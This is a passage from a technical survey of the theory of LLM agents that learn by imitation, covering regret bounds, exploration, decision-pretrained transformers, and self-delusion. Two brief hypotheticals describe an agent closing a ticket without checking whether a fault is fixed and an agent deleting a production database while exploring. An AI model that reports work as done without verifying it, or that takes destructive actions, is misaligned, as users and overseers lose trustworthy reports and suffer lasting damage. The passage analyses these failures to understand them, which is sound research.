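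On 417 harder tasks, some with apps that appear in none of the demonstrations, the chosen pair solved 38.7% and the fixed handwritten trajectory solved 33.6%. The advantage of choosing shrank from 15 points to 5, as one would expect if much of what the examples provide is specific to the apps they show. Each extra trajectory used about 100,000 more tokens per task because the agent rereads it at every step. Short excerpts, selected at each step to match the agent's latest reasoning, added few tokens and generally helped, though less than whole trajectories did.

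## What has been proved about agents that plan by Bayesian imitation?

The averaging formula describes how an ideal model predicts what a demonstrator would do next. An agent must also earn reward in an environment it does not yet know, and predicting an expert well may be a poor way to learn about that environment. For language-model agents, He, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *From Words to Actions* that an ideally trained model imitates a weighted average of experts, that following this average can lose substantial reward, and that occasional exploration limits the loss.

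### Planner, Actor and Reporter

Suppose a user asks a robot arm to move a teapot from the stove to a shelf. In the system He and colleagues analyse, a language model (the Planner) breaks the task into subgoals such as "grasp the teapot" and "lift the teapot". A separately trained controller (the Actor) turns each subgoal into movements. The Reporter then describes the new physical state in words, and the Planner reads this description before choosing the next subgoal. A coding agent has roughly the same parts if a main model gives instructions to a smaller model or a tool and the surrounding program returns the output, although its Reporter has almost nothing to translate.

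In each episode, which is one attempt at a task, the Planner chooses $H$ subgoals, and the Actor takes a fixed number of low-level actions for each. He and colleagues treat the Actor's behaviour as fixed and study only the Planner. Choosing subgoal $g$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with probability $P_z(s' \mid s, g)$, where the latent variable $z$ combines the environment's dynamics with the Actor's skill. "Lift the teapot" may fail because the handle is slippery or because the Actor has a weak grip, but the Planner needs only the probability of failure. The Planner is given the user's request $\omega$, which can change between episodes, but it has to infer $z$, which stays the same.

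Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, so an episode earns at most $H$. Let $J_z(\pi, \omega)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in one episode. Over $T$ episodes, the regret is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_z(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[J_z(\pi_z^*, \omega^t) - J_z(\pi^t, \omega^t)\big],$$

where $\pi^t$ is the agent's policy in episode $t$ and $\pi_z^*$ is the best policy for someone who knows $z$. If regret grows in proportion to $T$, the agent keeps losing the same amount per episode. If it grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the average loss per episode approaches zero.

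### Training data with an expert's answers

The theorems assume an unusual kind of training data. Each training sequence has its own $z$, drawn from a prior, and contains $T_p$ episodes. At every step, a **behaviour policy** picks a subgoal, which the Actor carries out, and an expert who knows $z$ records the best subgoal for that step. The model's context contains the behaviour policy's subgoals and their results, but the model is trained to predict the expert's subgoals.

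In the moto repair, for example, the context might show an agent searching the backend code and finding nothing useful, while the label for that step is "open the request handler".

Ordinary next-token prediction instead trains a model to predict whatever the writer actually did next, good or bad. He and colleagues suggest that sentences with expert knowledge can come from sites such as Wikipedia. Such text could teach a model what experts do in general, but it rarely corrects somebody else's attempt step by step. Fine-tuning data could include such corrections if a stronger model or a developer labelled the steps of a weaker agent's trajectories. The theorems therefore seem to describe one possible kind of fine-tuning better than they describe pretraining.

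### What an ideal model recommends

At step $h$ of episode $t$, the prompt $\mathrm{pt}_h^t$ contains all earlier episodes, the current request $\omega^t$ and the current episode so far, $\tau_h^t$. In what He and colleagues call the perfect setting, the model's probability for the next subgoal equals the true conditional probability of the expert's label. The prediction is therefore an average over latent tasks, as before, with environments as the tasks. Once $z$ is known, the expert's label depends only on the current request and the current episode, so each environment contributes its own optimal policy. Earlier episodes matter only as evidence about $z$. This gives Proposition 4.2:

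$$\pi_{\mathrm{LLM}}(g \mid \tau_h^t, \omega^t) = \sum_z \pi_z^*(g \mid \tau_h^t, \omega^t)\, P(z \mid \mathrm{pt}_h^t).$$

He et al. call this Bayesian aggregated imitation learning. Only the environment's responses affect the weights. The behaviour policy has no access to $z$, so its probabilities cancel and the subgoals in the prompt do not count as evidence about $z$.

Suppose two environments are equally likely, and a subgoal succeeds 90% of the time in one and 30% in the other. The agent tries it once and fails. The first environment's posterior probability falls to $0.1/(0.1 + 0.7) = 12.5\%$, and the model gives the second environment's expert 87.5% of the weight.

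Gupta and colleagues gave their agent demonstrations by putting solved tasks in the prompt. Here the prompt holds only the agent's own history, including its failures, and every expert it imitates comes from the training data. The history determines only how much weight each expert gets.

### How the advice can fail

These experts already know $z$, so they never have to investigate it. For example, an engineer who knows a repository opens the right file straight away, so a record of this doesn't show how a newcomer would find the file. An average of such experts includes no deliberate information-gathering.

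Proposition 4.3 makes this precise with an example, which we can restate for a coding agent. For each ticket, the agent can either patch a client library by hand or regenerate it with an unfamiliar tool. There are 100 equally likely environments:

| Environment | Reward for patching | Chance that the tool works (reward 1, otherwise 0) | Expert's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 0.5 | 100% | Tool |
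| $z_2$ to $z_{100}$ | 0.5 | 49% in $z_2$, falling evenly to 0% in $z_{100}$ | Patch |

Suppose the true environment is $z_1$. Only one expert in 100 recommends the tool, so the ideal model recommends it with probability 0.01. Patching gives the same result in every environment and so teaches the agent nothing. The probabilities stay where they are until the agent happens to try the tool. The chance that it never does so in $T$ episodes is $(1 - 1/|\mathcal{Z}|)^T$, where $|\mathcal{Z}|$ is the number of environments, and in that case it loses 0.5 per episode. Hence

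$$\mathrm{Reg}_{z_1}(T) \ge 0.5\,T\left(1 - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Z}|}\right)^{T}.$$

With 100 environments and 100 episodes, this is $50 \times 0.366 \approx 18$, more than a third of the most the agent could lose.

He et al. describe this as linear regret, but the bound is linear only if the number of environments grows with the number of episodes. If the number of environments stays at 100, the bound peaks at around 100 episodes and falls to 0.02 by 1,000.

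The bound ignores what happens after the first try, but the example is simple enough to work out in full. The first success with the tool raises the probability of $z_1$ from 1% to only 4%, and it takes five successes to reach about two thirds. If the agent runs forever, its expected total regret is about 68. So an agent that samples from the averaged policy explores, but slowly and by accident.

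An agent that always takes the most probable subgoal does much worse here. It patches every time, learns nothing and loses 0.5 in every episode, so its regret grows linearly, even with a fixed set of 100 environments. This case is a bigger concern than the one in the proposition for developers who run agents at a low sampling temperature, which favours the most probable output.

### Exploring on purpose

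The remedy that He and colleagues propose is simple. Before each episode the Planner tosses a biased coin. With probability $\varepsilon$ it follows a separate exploration policy for the whole episode, and otherwise it follows the model's advice. (The printed pseudocode swaps the two branches, but the proof has them this way round.)

The exploration policy has to produce trajectories that distinguish the environments. It is **$\eta$-distinguishable** if the squared Hellinger distance between its trajectory distributions in any two different environments is at least $\eta$. He et al. define this distance with the factor of ½, so it lies between 0 and 1. If exploring means trying the tool, the distance between $z_1$ and $z_2$ is $1 - \sqrt{0.49} = 0.3$, and a few tries will be enough to distinguish them.

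The other condition, prior coverage, is that no environment is more than $c_{\mathcal{Z}}$ times as likely as another under the prior. Theorem 4.6 then says that in the perfect setting, for every environment $z$,

$$\mathrm{Reg}_z(T) \le \tilde{O}\left(H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{T}{\eta}\,\log\!\big(c_{\mathcal{Z}}|\mathcal{Z}|\sqrt{T}\big)}\right), \quad \text{with } \varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{H\log(c_{\mathcal{Z}}|\mathcal{Z}|\sqrt{T})}{T\eta}}.$$

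The $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and further logarithms.

The proof balances two sources of lost reward. An exploratory episode can lose at most $H$, so together these episodes lose at most about $HT\varepsilon$. In the other episodes, the agent loses reward only to the extent that the posterior still gives weight to wrong environments. After $n$ exploratory episodes, this weight is at most about $2\log(c_{\mathcal{Z}}|\mathcal{Z}|/\delta)/(\eta n)$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Summing over episodes gives a bound on the second loss proportional to $H^2/(\eta\varepsilon)$, again ignoring logarithms. More exploration raises the first bound and lowers the second, and the $\varepsilon$ above makes them roughly equal.

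For example, with 100 equally likely environments, five subgoals per episode and $\eta = 0.1$, the formula gives $\varepsilon = 21\%$ for 10,000 episodes and 2.4% for a million.

The theorem's rule probably requires far more exploration than necessary. An intermediate inequality in the proof shows that the odds of a wrong environment shrink exponentially with the number of exploratory episodes, so the agent could explore at the start and then stop. Over 10,000 episodes, about 210 exploratory ones would be enough to push the total weight of all the wrong environments below 1 in 10,000 with high probability, compared with about 2,100 under the theorem's rule. Exploring this way would make regret grow like $\log T$ instead of $\sqrt{T}$. Spreading exploration out would make more sense if the environment could change, but the theorem assumes that it doesn't.

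The theorem also requires the agent to distinguish environments even when they call for the same action. In the tool example, $z_2$ and $z_3$ have success rates of 49% and 48.5%, and both experts choose to patch. The squared distance between them is about 0.0000125, so $\eta$ can be no larger. The formula for $\varepsilon$ then gives a value above 1 until there are about 1.9 million episodes. So the theorem isn't useful for the example that motivates it, even though a handful of tries would be enough to decide what to do. Defining $\eta$ to ignore differences that don't affect the decision would presumably help.

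Finally, the bound assumes that exploration does limited harm, because each episode can lose at most $H$ and the next one starts afresh. The model therefore excludes lasting damage, such as an agent deleting a production database while exploring.

### When training is imperfect

Theorem 5.7 drops the perfect setting. Its bound is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_z(T) \le \tilde{O}\left(H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{T}{\eta}\log\!\big(c_{\mathcal{Z}}|\mathcal{Z}|\sqrt{T}\big)} + H^2\,T\,\Delta_p\right),$$

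$$\Delta_p = \frac{\Delta_{\mathrm{Rep}}^2}{\eta\lambda_R} + \frac{2\Delta_{\mathrm{Rep}}}{\lambda_R} + \lambda_S\,\Delta_{\mathrm{LLM}}.$$

The first term is the old bound. In the second, $\Delta_{\mathrm{LLM}}$ bounds the average total variation distance between the trained model's predictions and the ideal ones, and $\Delta_{\mathrm{Rep}}$ bounds the same distance for the Reporter. The constants $\lambda_R$ and $\lambda_S$ describe how well the training data cover what happens in use. If a coding agent receives the program's exact output, $\Delta_{\mathrm{Rep}}$ is close to zero and almost only $\lambda_S\Delta_{\mathrm{LLM}}$ remains in the second term.

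The added term grows in proportion to $T$ because the model's weights are fixed, and exploration in context cannot remove its errors. With $H = 5$, $\Delta_{\mathrm{LLM}} = 0.001$ and $\lambda_S = 1$, the term adds at most 0.025 per episode, or 250 over 10,000 episodes, which would be tolerable since an episode can earn up to 5. To keep total regret growing like $\sqrt{T}$, however, the training error has to shrink like $1/\sqrt{T}$, so a longer deployment needs more training data.

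How much more depends on how fast the error falls. He et al. say it falls as one over the square root of the amount of training data, but the bound they take from Zhang et al. also has a term that falls only as one over the fourth root. There is also an approximation error, which only a larger or better-suited network can reduce.

### Which assumptions could hold for present agents?

The assumption that there are finitely many environments is one of the milder ones. A coding agent may face enormously many combinations of repository, tools and Actor, but the bound depends on the logarithm of that number. Going from 100 environments to a trillion raises $\log|\mathcal{Z}|$ only from 4.6 to 27.6. The requirements that the agent's actual environment is one of them and that it stays fixed are harder to meet. For example, a repository changes every time somebody merges a patch.

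The dependence on prior coverage is also logarithmic, so an environment can be rare in training without much harm. He et al. defend the coverage assumption by arguing that an environment with negligible prior probability almost never occurs, so there is no need to plan for it. This argument is unconvincing for an agent working inside a company, because the company's private build system may be almost absent from the training data and still be the one environment that matters to the user.

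The analysis of training error assumes that every token has at least probability $c_0$ after every possible text. The idea is that there is usually more than one way to say something. This is reasonable for prose but false for tool calls and file contents, where often only one token is correct. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a floor of one in a million would take about 10% of the probability away from that token. A much smaller floor would do less damage. The assumption looks like a technical convenience, and it matters less than the next two. (A further assumption, that the vectors representing tokens have bounded length, is harmless.)

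The coverage assumption for prompts is the most serious problem. Like the factor $\kappa$ in Zhang and colleagues' bound, $\lambda_S$ limits how much more likely a history can be in use than in training. Suppose an agent chooses between two subgoals once per episode, and the behaviour policy chose between them at random. If the agent chooses deterministically, its history after 10 episodes is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as likely in use as in training. After 100 episodes the factor is about $10^{30}$. So $\lambda_S$ can grow exponentially with the length of the history, and it is constant only because the theorem fixes a maximum length. Even at $\lambda_S = 1{,}000$, the training error in the earlier calculation would add 25 per episode to a bound on a quantity that cannot exceed 5.

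Lin, Bai and Mei (2023) face the same obstacle in *Transformers as Decision Makers*. They prove that supervised training can find near-optimal learning algorithms if the number of samples scales with a similar ratio between the expert algorithm and the algorithm that gathered the data.

Better data can prevent the explosion. Suppose there are 100 equally likely environments, and in each, a tenth of the training histories come from the agent that people will later use. Any history, however long, is then at most $10 \times 100 = 1{,}000$ times as likely in use as in training. Developers who train on their agent's own trajectories are closer to this case, but further training changes the agent, so they may have to collect new histories.

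The last assumption is that deployment includes no more episodes than a training sequence, $T \le T_p$. This is hard to meet because the theorem's bound is useful only over many episodes. Ignoring constants and hidden logarithms, the bound in Theorem 4.6 is lower than the trivial one, $HT$, only when $T$ exceeds $H\log(c_{\mathcal{Z}}|\mathcal{Z}|\sqrt{T})/\eta$. With five subgoals, $\eta = 0.1$ and 100 equally likely environments, this threshold is about 380 episodes. If every turn of a 72-turn coding trajectory counts as a subgoal, it is about 6,500. With 64,000 tokens per episode, the prompt and each training sequence would then each hold over 400 million tokens. The theory is thus most relevant to a Planner that chooses a few broad subgoals and reads short reports.

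Another assumption is the perfect setting itself, which Theorem 5.7 replaces with a small average error. The tests of order and consistency in language models give mixed support for even approximate Bayesian updating. *Position* (2026), which argues that the software coordinating agents should be consistent with Bayes' rule, concludes that an explicit record of the system's beliefs is still needed despite the evidence for implicit updating. Kang is more optimistic about repeated games, where the other players' strategies take the place of $z$.

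### Simulating the environment and directing several Actors

A Planner can also use the model to predict the next observation instead of the best subgoal. He et al. prove that an ideal model then acts as a posterior-weighted average of the possible environments. The Planner can test plans in this simulation and choose the one with the highest predicted reward. This requires no expert labels, but the Planner must have the reward function and be able to find the best plan.

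Deliberate exploration matters more when the Planner maximises simulated reward. In the earlier example, the tool's chance of success averaged over the 100 environments is about 25%, so its simulated reward is about 0.25, against 0.5 for patching. Without exploration, the Planner will always patch, and will lose 0.5 per episode if the true environment is $z_1$. With exploration, the planning part of the bound grows like $H\sqrt{T/\eta}$, a slightly better dependence on $H$ than before. The training-error part requires stronger coverage, because the bound divides by the smallest probability of any history in the training data. If the histories contain 100 random binary choices, that probability is at most $2^{-100}$.

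When a Planner directs $K$ Actors, the regret bound in the perfect setting is $\sqrt{K}$ times as large as with one Actor. If the Actors' skills vary independently, the number of possible skill combinations grows exponentially with $K$, which multiplies the bound by about another $\sqrt{K}$. With four Actors, the bound is then about four times as large.

### Decision-pretrained transformers

The main predecessor of this work is the decision-pretrained transformer, from *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023). Given a record of interactions with an unknown task, it learns to predict the optimal action in a new state. The data have the same form as in He and colleagues' theory, with somebody else's behaviour as context and an expert's action as the label. The models were small transformers trained from scratch on simple decision problems,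 with no language pretraining.

Lee and colleagues prove that, with ideal training, such a model behaves exactly like **posterior sampling**. This is an older algorithm that draws one task from the posterior at the start of each episode and follows the optimal policy for it until the end. They then bound its *Bayesian* regret, which is the average regret over tasks:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\mathrm{Reg}_z(K)\big] \le \tilde{O}\big(C\,H^{3/2} S\sqrt{AK}\big),$$

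for $K$ episodes with $S$ states and $A$ actions, where no task is more than $C$ times as likely in use as in training. This bound needs neither a separate exploration policy nor $\eta$. On the other hand, $C$ multiplies the whole bound, whereas He and colleagues' $c_{\mathcal{Z}}$ appears only in a logarithm.

The tool example shows how much the averaging matters. In $z_1$, an agent that samples from the averaged policy has an expected total regret of about 68. In the other 99 environments, it soon sees the tool fail and stops using it, with an average regret of about 0.3. The average over all 100 is just under 1. Posterior sampling is therefore very good for a developer whose agent works in many environments drawn from the training distribution. A user in $z_1$ would prefer a guarantee like that of He and colleagues, which holds for every environment.

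The two theories also differ within an episode. Posterior sampling follows one expert throughout, whereas an agent that uses He and colleagues' formula averages the experts again at every step, like the agent that looked in the wrong settings file half the time. In a longer task, this averaging can prevent exploration almost entirely. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor, with the goal ten steps away at one of the ends, and each episode lasts ten steps. Posterior sampling locates the goal in one episode. With step-by-step averaging, the chance of reaching either end in an episode is $2 \times (1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 512. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem in their theorem by also giving the model its own earlier actions in the episode, labelled as though the expert had chosen them. They left these actions out of most of their experiments with longer tasks, which is one reason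 not to treat the experiments as a test of the theorem.

The transformer nevertheless performed well in experiments. On problems with five options of unknown average reward, it matched two standard exploration algorithms, although nobody had trained it to explore. In Dark Room, an agent searches a 10-by-10 grid for a hidden goal and earns reward only while at the goal. Given random interactions that earned an average total reward of 1.1, the transformer earned 61.5 on goals absent from its training data. Results were about as good when Lee and colleagues replaced the optimal labels with actions from policies they had trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. This is encouraging because exactly optimal labels are rarely available, but training a separate policy for each of 80 goals is only practical for small tasks.

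Another of their results gives the transformer a better regret bound than the algorithm that gathered its context data. If each action's reward is a linear function of $d$ hidden features, the transformer's regret is at most of order $d\sqrt{K}$, even if that algorithm did not use the linear structure. The standard bound for the algorithm is of order $\sqrt{AK}$, which is much larger when there are many actions and few features. The improvement is possible because the expert labels reveal the linear structure.

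### Doing without optimal labels

Later work tries to reduce the need for an expert who knows the best action. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) replaces rewards with preferences. The prompt records which of two actions, or which of two trajectories, somebody preferred. The first method in the paper still learns from optimal-action labels, but it shows that preferences alone can give a model enough information about a new task. Two further methods don't use those labels. On simple choice problems, navigation and simulated robot control, the models performed about as well as ones trained with rewards. The preferences in the main experiments are synthetic, generated from a hidden reward function. The support for the approach is experimental, and the paper has no counterpart to Theorem 4.6.

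This might suit agents whose tasks have no automatic test, because a user can often say which of two attempts is better. It does not solve the exploration problem by itself, since a comparison is informative only if the agent tried something new in at least one attempt.

Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, instead keep the rewards. They construct a one-layer transformer with simplified attention that reads a trajectory with its rewards and outputs the update a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm would make. They also prove that training converges to this solution if it starts close enough. Such a model imitates a learning procedure instead of an expert who already knows the answer, so what it copies can include exploration. The proof applies to a network far simpler than a language model, trained on the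 algorithm's own updates.

There is less evidence on whether ordinary language models explore well enough without such training. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the regret of GPT-4 and other models of that period in repeated decisions. Regret often grew more slowly than the number of rounds, but GPT-4 failed in some simple cases. In most of these tests, the models saw the outcome of every option after each round, so they did not need to explore. To fix the failures, Park and colleagues trained models directly to lower their regret, which also requires no optimal-action labels.

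*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) examines models that choose experiments over successive cycles. Reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces, but the strength of their stated intention to explore did not correlate with how rare or novel their choices were, and correlated only weakly with how much new ground they covered. Letting the models reason before acting strengthened their bias against exploration. He and colleagues' theorems concern a different setting, and a second model judged the intentions, perhaps imperfectly. Still, these results are a good reason to put the decision to explore outside the model, as He and colleagues do with a coin toss, instead of asking for exploration in the prompt.

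## When does an agent mistake its own actions for evidence?

An agent's prompt soon fills with its own commands, in the same format as a demonstrator's. An agent that writes its settings to `config.yaml` and later reads the same file stays consistent because it treats its own command as a demonstrator's. This causes errors when demonstrators act on facts that the agent cannot see. A demonstrator's choice is evidence about those facts, and the agent wrongly treats its own choice as evidence too, although it chose without knowing them. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this error **self-delusion**.

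### Two boxes

A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box holds a frog. Somebody tells the demonstrator where the prize is, and the demonstrator opens that box. Each record includes which box the demonstrator opened and what was inside, but not the tip. Half of the records are "box 1, prize" and half are "box 2, prize", so none contains a frog.

A model trained on these records predicts the demonstrator as well as anyone could without the tip. It gives each box a probability of 1/2, and once the demonstrator has opened one, it predicts a prize with certainty and is always right.

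When the model chooses instead, it samples a box from its own prediction, say box 1. Its context contains the same words as before, so it again predicts a prize with certainty, but the true probability is 1/2. More records of the same kind would not help, because the prediction is already correct for those records.

A software agent can easily mistake its own actions for evidence. Suppose engineers restart a cache server only when a dashboard shows that the cache is out of date, and the logs record the restarts but not the dashboard. In those logs, a restart nearly always fixes the fault. An agent trained on them that restarts the server on a guess will predict that the fault is gone, and it may close the ticket without checking.

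### Conditioning and intervening

Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, use a garden sprinkler to explain the difference between **conditioning** on an event and **intervening** to cause it. The season affects how often the sprinkler runs. Say the dry season lasts half the year, and the sprinkler runs on 90% of days in the dry season and 10% of days in the wet one. If you see the sprinkler running and condition on that, the probability that it is the dry season rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If you intervene by switching it on yourself, written with the do-operator as $do(\text{on})$, the probability stays at 0.5.

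The effect of an intervention is simple to calculate once we know what causes what. In a causal model, the joint probability of all the variables is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. To intervene on a variable, we fix its value and remove its factor from the product, leaving the other factors unchanged.

For the two boxes, let $\theta$ be the position of the prize, $a$ the opened box and $o$ its contents. The joint probability is $p(\theta)\,\pi^\star(a \mid \theta)\,p(o \mid \theta, a)$. Conditioning on the choice of box 1 gives

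$$p(\theta = 1 \mid a = 1) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times 1}{\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0} = 1.$$

Intervening deletes the factor $\pi^\star(a \mid \theta)$, so that

$$p(\theta = 1 \mid do(a = 1)) = \frac{\tfrac12}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac12} = \tfrac12, \qquad p(\text{prize} \mid do(a = 1)) = \tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0 = \tfrac12.$$

The agent still learns from what happens next. If it finds a frog, it can conclude that the prize is in the other box.

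The correct calculation depends on the direction of causation. If somebody put the prize in whichever box the demonstrator was about to open, choosing box 1 would guarantee a prize, and the records would look the same. The calculation therefore requires knowing the causal structure as well as the probabilities, as Ortega and colleagues stress.

### Over many turns

In a longer interaction, the two ways of updating give

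$$p(\theta \mid a_{1:t}, o_{1:t}) \propto p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{t} \pi^\star(a_i \mid \theta, h_i)\, p(o_i \mid \theta, h_i, a_i),$$

$$p(\theta \mid do(a_{1:t}), o_{1:t}) \propto p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{t} p(o_i \mid \theta, h_i, a_i).$$

The agent should average the demonstrators' policies using the second set of weights. Sampling from this average is Thompson sampling (also called posterior sampling), except that the agent draws a new sample at every decision instead of once per episode. According to results that Ortega and colleagues cite, this method converges to the demonstrator's policy under broad conditions.

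They also give the example of a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The demonstrator knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. Suppose arm 1 is best, and the agent starts by pulling arm 3 and wins nothing. If it treats the pull as an intervention, the probability that arm 3 is best falls from 0.2 to $0.25/(0.25 + 4 \times 0.75) = 0.08$. If it instead conditions on the pull as evidence of which arm is best, arm 3 gets a weight of $0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.15$ and each other arm gets $0.1 \times 0.75 = 0.075$, so the probability rises to $0.15/0.45 = 0.33$ even though the arm lost.

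Over 20 rounds, the agent that conditioned on its own pulls settled on a wrong arm in two of three runs. The agent that treated its pulls as interventions was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three. Three runs are very few, but a calculation shows why the first agent gets stuck. Once it is almost sure of a wrong arm, its own choices add an average of 0.90 units of log evidence per round for that arm over the best one, while the payouts remove only 0.38. The two effects would balance if the feedback were misleading one time in seven instead of one in four. The agent tends to escape from a wrong arm if feedback misleads it less often than one time in seven, but can stay there forever if feedback misleads it more often.

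In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) found such sharp thresholds in 2,000-round simulations of a similar problem. They call the endless repetition **latching**, which others had already noticed in self-driving cars that imitated human steering and braking. Latching was less likely when demonstrators made more mistakes, because their choices were weaker evidence. The agent that treated its actions as interventions matched the demonstrator wherever the feedback carried any information.

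### When the problem does not arise

If the agent sees everything the demonstrator used, its own actions can't mislead it about a hidden fact. For example, if the box that holds the prize is labelled, the agent gets the same answer whether it conditions on its actions or treats them as interventions. The two answers also nearly agree if observations soon reveal the hidden fact, as when an error message names the faulty file and line. Ortega and colleagues expect this to protect agents in many domains. Much software work is probably like this, but a production fault with a vague bug report is not.

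Conditioning is also harmless for an ideal predictor if the hidden variable affects only what the demonstrator does, like a preference for `config.yaml`.

Temporary self-delusion can even be useful. The transformer in Lee and colleagues' theorem reaches the end of the corridor because it acts as if the goal were at whichever end it happened to start walking towards, and keeps going until it finds out whether the goal is there.

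He et al. avoid self-delusion by training on data from a behaviour policy that has no access to $z$, so the model's updates match the posterior for interventions. In the two-box case, such a policy would open boxes at random and find a frog half the time, while a separate label would identify the correct box. A model trained on these records would correctly assign probability 1/2 to finding a prize after its own choice.

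The planning theorem depends heavily on this property, which ordinary text lacks because authors act on what they know. In the choice between patching a client library by hand and regenerating it with an unfamiliar tool, suppose the context had contained the experts' own actions. In the one environment out of 100 where the tool is best, the model would still start by patching with probability 0.99. But the expert for that environment never patches, so after a single patch the model would rule that environment out and never try the tool. Its expected loss would be about 0.5 per episode forever, compared with a total of about 68 under He and colleagues' data model.

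### Training on the agent's own attempts

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that they call counterfactual teaching:

1. The agent predicts what the demonstrator would do next.
2. It samples an action of its own from this prediction.
3. The demonstrator, who knows $\theta$, reveals what they would have done in that situation, and the agent pays the log loss on this answer.
4. The environment responds to the agent's action, and training continues from there. The demonstrator's answer does not enter the history.

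The proof is short. Under this scheme, the joint probability of $\theta$ and a history is

$$p(\theta)\prod_i \pi(a_i \mid h_i)\, p(o_i \mid \theta, h_i, a_i).$$

The agent's policy $\pi$ doesn't depend on $\theta$, so it cancels from the posterior. The demonstrator's answers therefore follow the average over $\theta$ with interventional weights, and predicting this distribution minimizes the log loss. The proof assumes the network can represent this distribution.

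The method needs a demonstrator who can respond to the agent's attempts, as when people correct an agent during training, so recorded demonstrations are not enough. If the agent's action differs from the recorded one, the record no longer shows what would have happened next. Another record may contain the agent's action but come from a case with a different value of the hidden variable $\theta$. Even a dataset with every possible sequence would not solve this without further assumptions about $\theta$, and Ortega and colleagues left the problem open.

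Swamy and colleagues ask when an agent with a long enough history can catch up with a better-informed demonstrator. They assume that the hidden context stays fixed during an episode and that the history eventually reveals what matters about it. For on-policy training, which uses situations the learner itself reaches, they prove that the average reward lost per step is eventually at most

$$C \times \varepsilon_\infty.$$

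Here $\varepsilon_\infty$ is the learner's long-run error in matching the demonstrator, and $C$ bounds the demonstrator's loss in recovering from one mistake. If the error goes to zero, so does the gap. For behaviour cloning, their bound adds up the errors from every step, including early steps when the context is still unclear. They also construct problems where the loss is that large, even though the learner's error on the demonstrator's trajectories falls to zero.

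A longer history alone can worsen performance. In one of their experiments, a simulated robot had to run at a target speed that only the demonstrator knew, though the learner could see whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Including the last five steps in the learner's input reduced the performance of behaviour cloning, but not that of a learner whose own attempts were labelled by the demonstrator. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) extends this theory to hidden contexts that change during an episode.

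### Acting as if one's later moves will be poor

One way to get good actions from a model trained on mixed demonstrators is to tell it that the attempt succeeds and ask what happens next. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can fail even when nothing about the environment is hidden.

In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds win for certain. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins with probability 1/2, and all others lose. Suppose the training data come from players who choose at random. A player starts with a heart and wins with probability $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$, and plays three diamonds with probability $\tfrac18$. Among winning games, the share that start with a diamond is therefore

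$$\frac{1/8}{1/8 + 1/4} = \frac13,$$

and two thirds start with a heart. A model that imitates the winners will usually start with a heart too, although a diamond is better. If it did start with a diamond, it would go on to play two more and win, because every winner who started that way did so. Its first choice reflects the random players' later moves instead of its own. Douglas and colleagues call this **predictor-policy incoherence**.

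A coding agent could have the same problem with a large refactoring that helps only if the agent updates every caller. If most developers in the data gave up halfway, quick hacks may be more common than refactorings among the successful attempts. An agent that imitates those attempts may then choose a hack, even if it would have finished the refactoring.

The remedy is to let the model play, train it on its own games and again condition on winning:

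| Policy | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Model conditioned on winning | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After retraining once | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After retraining twice | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After retraining three times | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Each round doubles the odds of starting with a diamond. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges to an optimal policy in any finite, fully observed environment with a win-or-lose reward at the end, if the initial policy gives every action a nonzero probability. The theorem uses exact probabilities, but a real model learns from a limited number of games and may never sample a rare winning strategy.

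In a test of the theory on tic-tac-toe, a small Decision Transformer, a network trained on trajectories labelled with their rewards, learned from all 255,168 possible games and then played to win against random opponents. After two rounds of training on its own games, its average score when it moved first had risen from 0.71 to 0.83, counting a draw as half a win. The measured incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. The theory predicts a decrease only in the limit, so the rise doesn't contradict it, but the results leave open whether less incoherence caused the better play.

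In an experiment on self-delusion, another small transformer was trained on demonstrations of opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game and five had a random one. The demonstrators knew the whole code, so they never had to try again. The trained model then acted as if flipping the last switches had opened the lock. Retraining it on its own attempts, with failures labelled as such, reduced the error in its predictions of success from 1.39 to 0.18 on the study's measure, but raised its rate of opening the lock only from 16.3% to 17.1%. Retraining therefore mostly helped the model recognise failure, which is still useful in an agent that can run a test before it reports success.

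### Tests on language models

Current language models seem to treat their own output as evidence, although few experiments isolate self-delusion in Ortega and colleagues' sense. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with numerical values and had them keep a running total as words arrived one at a time. They then replaced the models' earlier answers with a set in which a chosen share were wrong. Models were less accurate at turn 100 when more of the earlier answers were wrong, and larger models were no less affected. Models that reasoned in writing before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes.

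Nothing about the task was hidden here, so the models did not infer anything false about the world. A plausible explanation is that they treated errors as evidence about the author. Suppose half of all authors make an error in 1% of steps and half in 20%. After one error, the author is careless with probability $0.2/0.21 = 95\%$, and the predicted error rate rises from 10.5% to 19%. This update is correct for a predictor, but an agent that acts on its predictions will make more errors after its first one.

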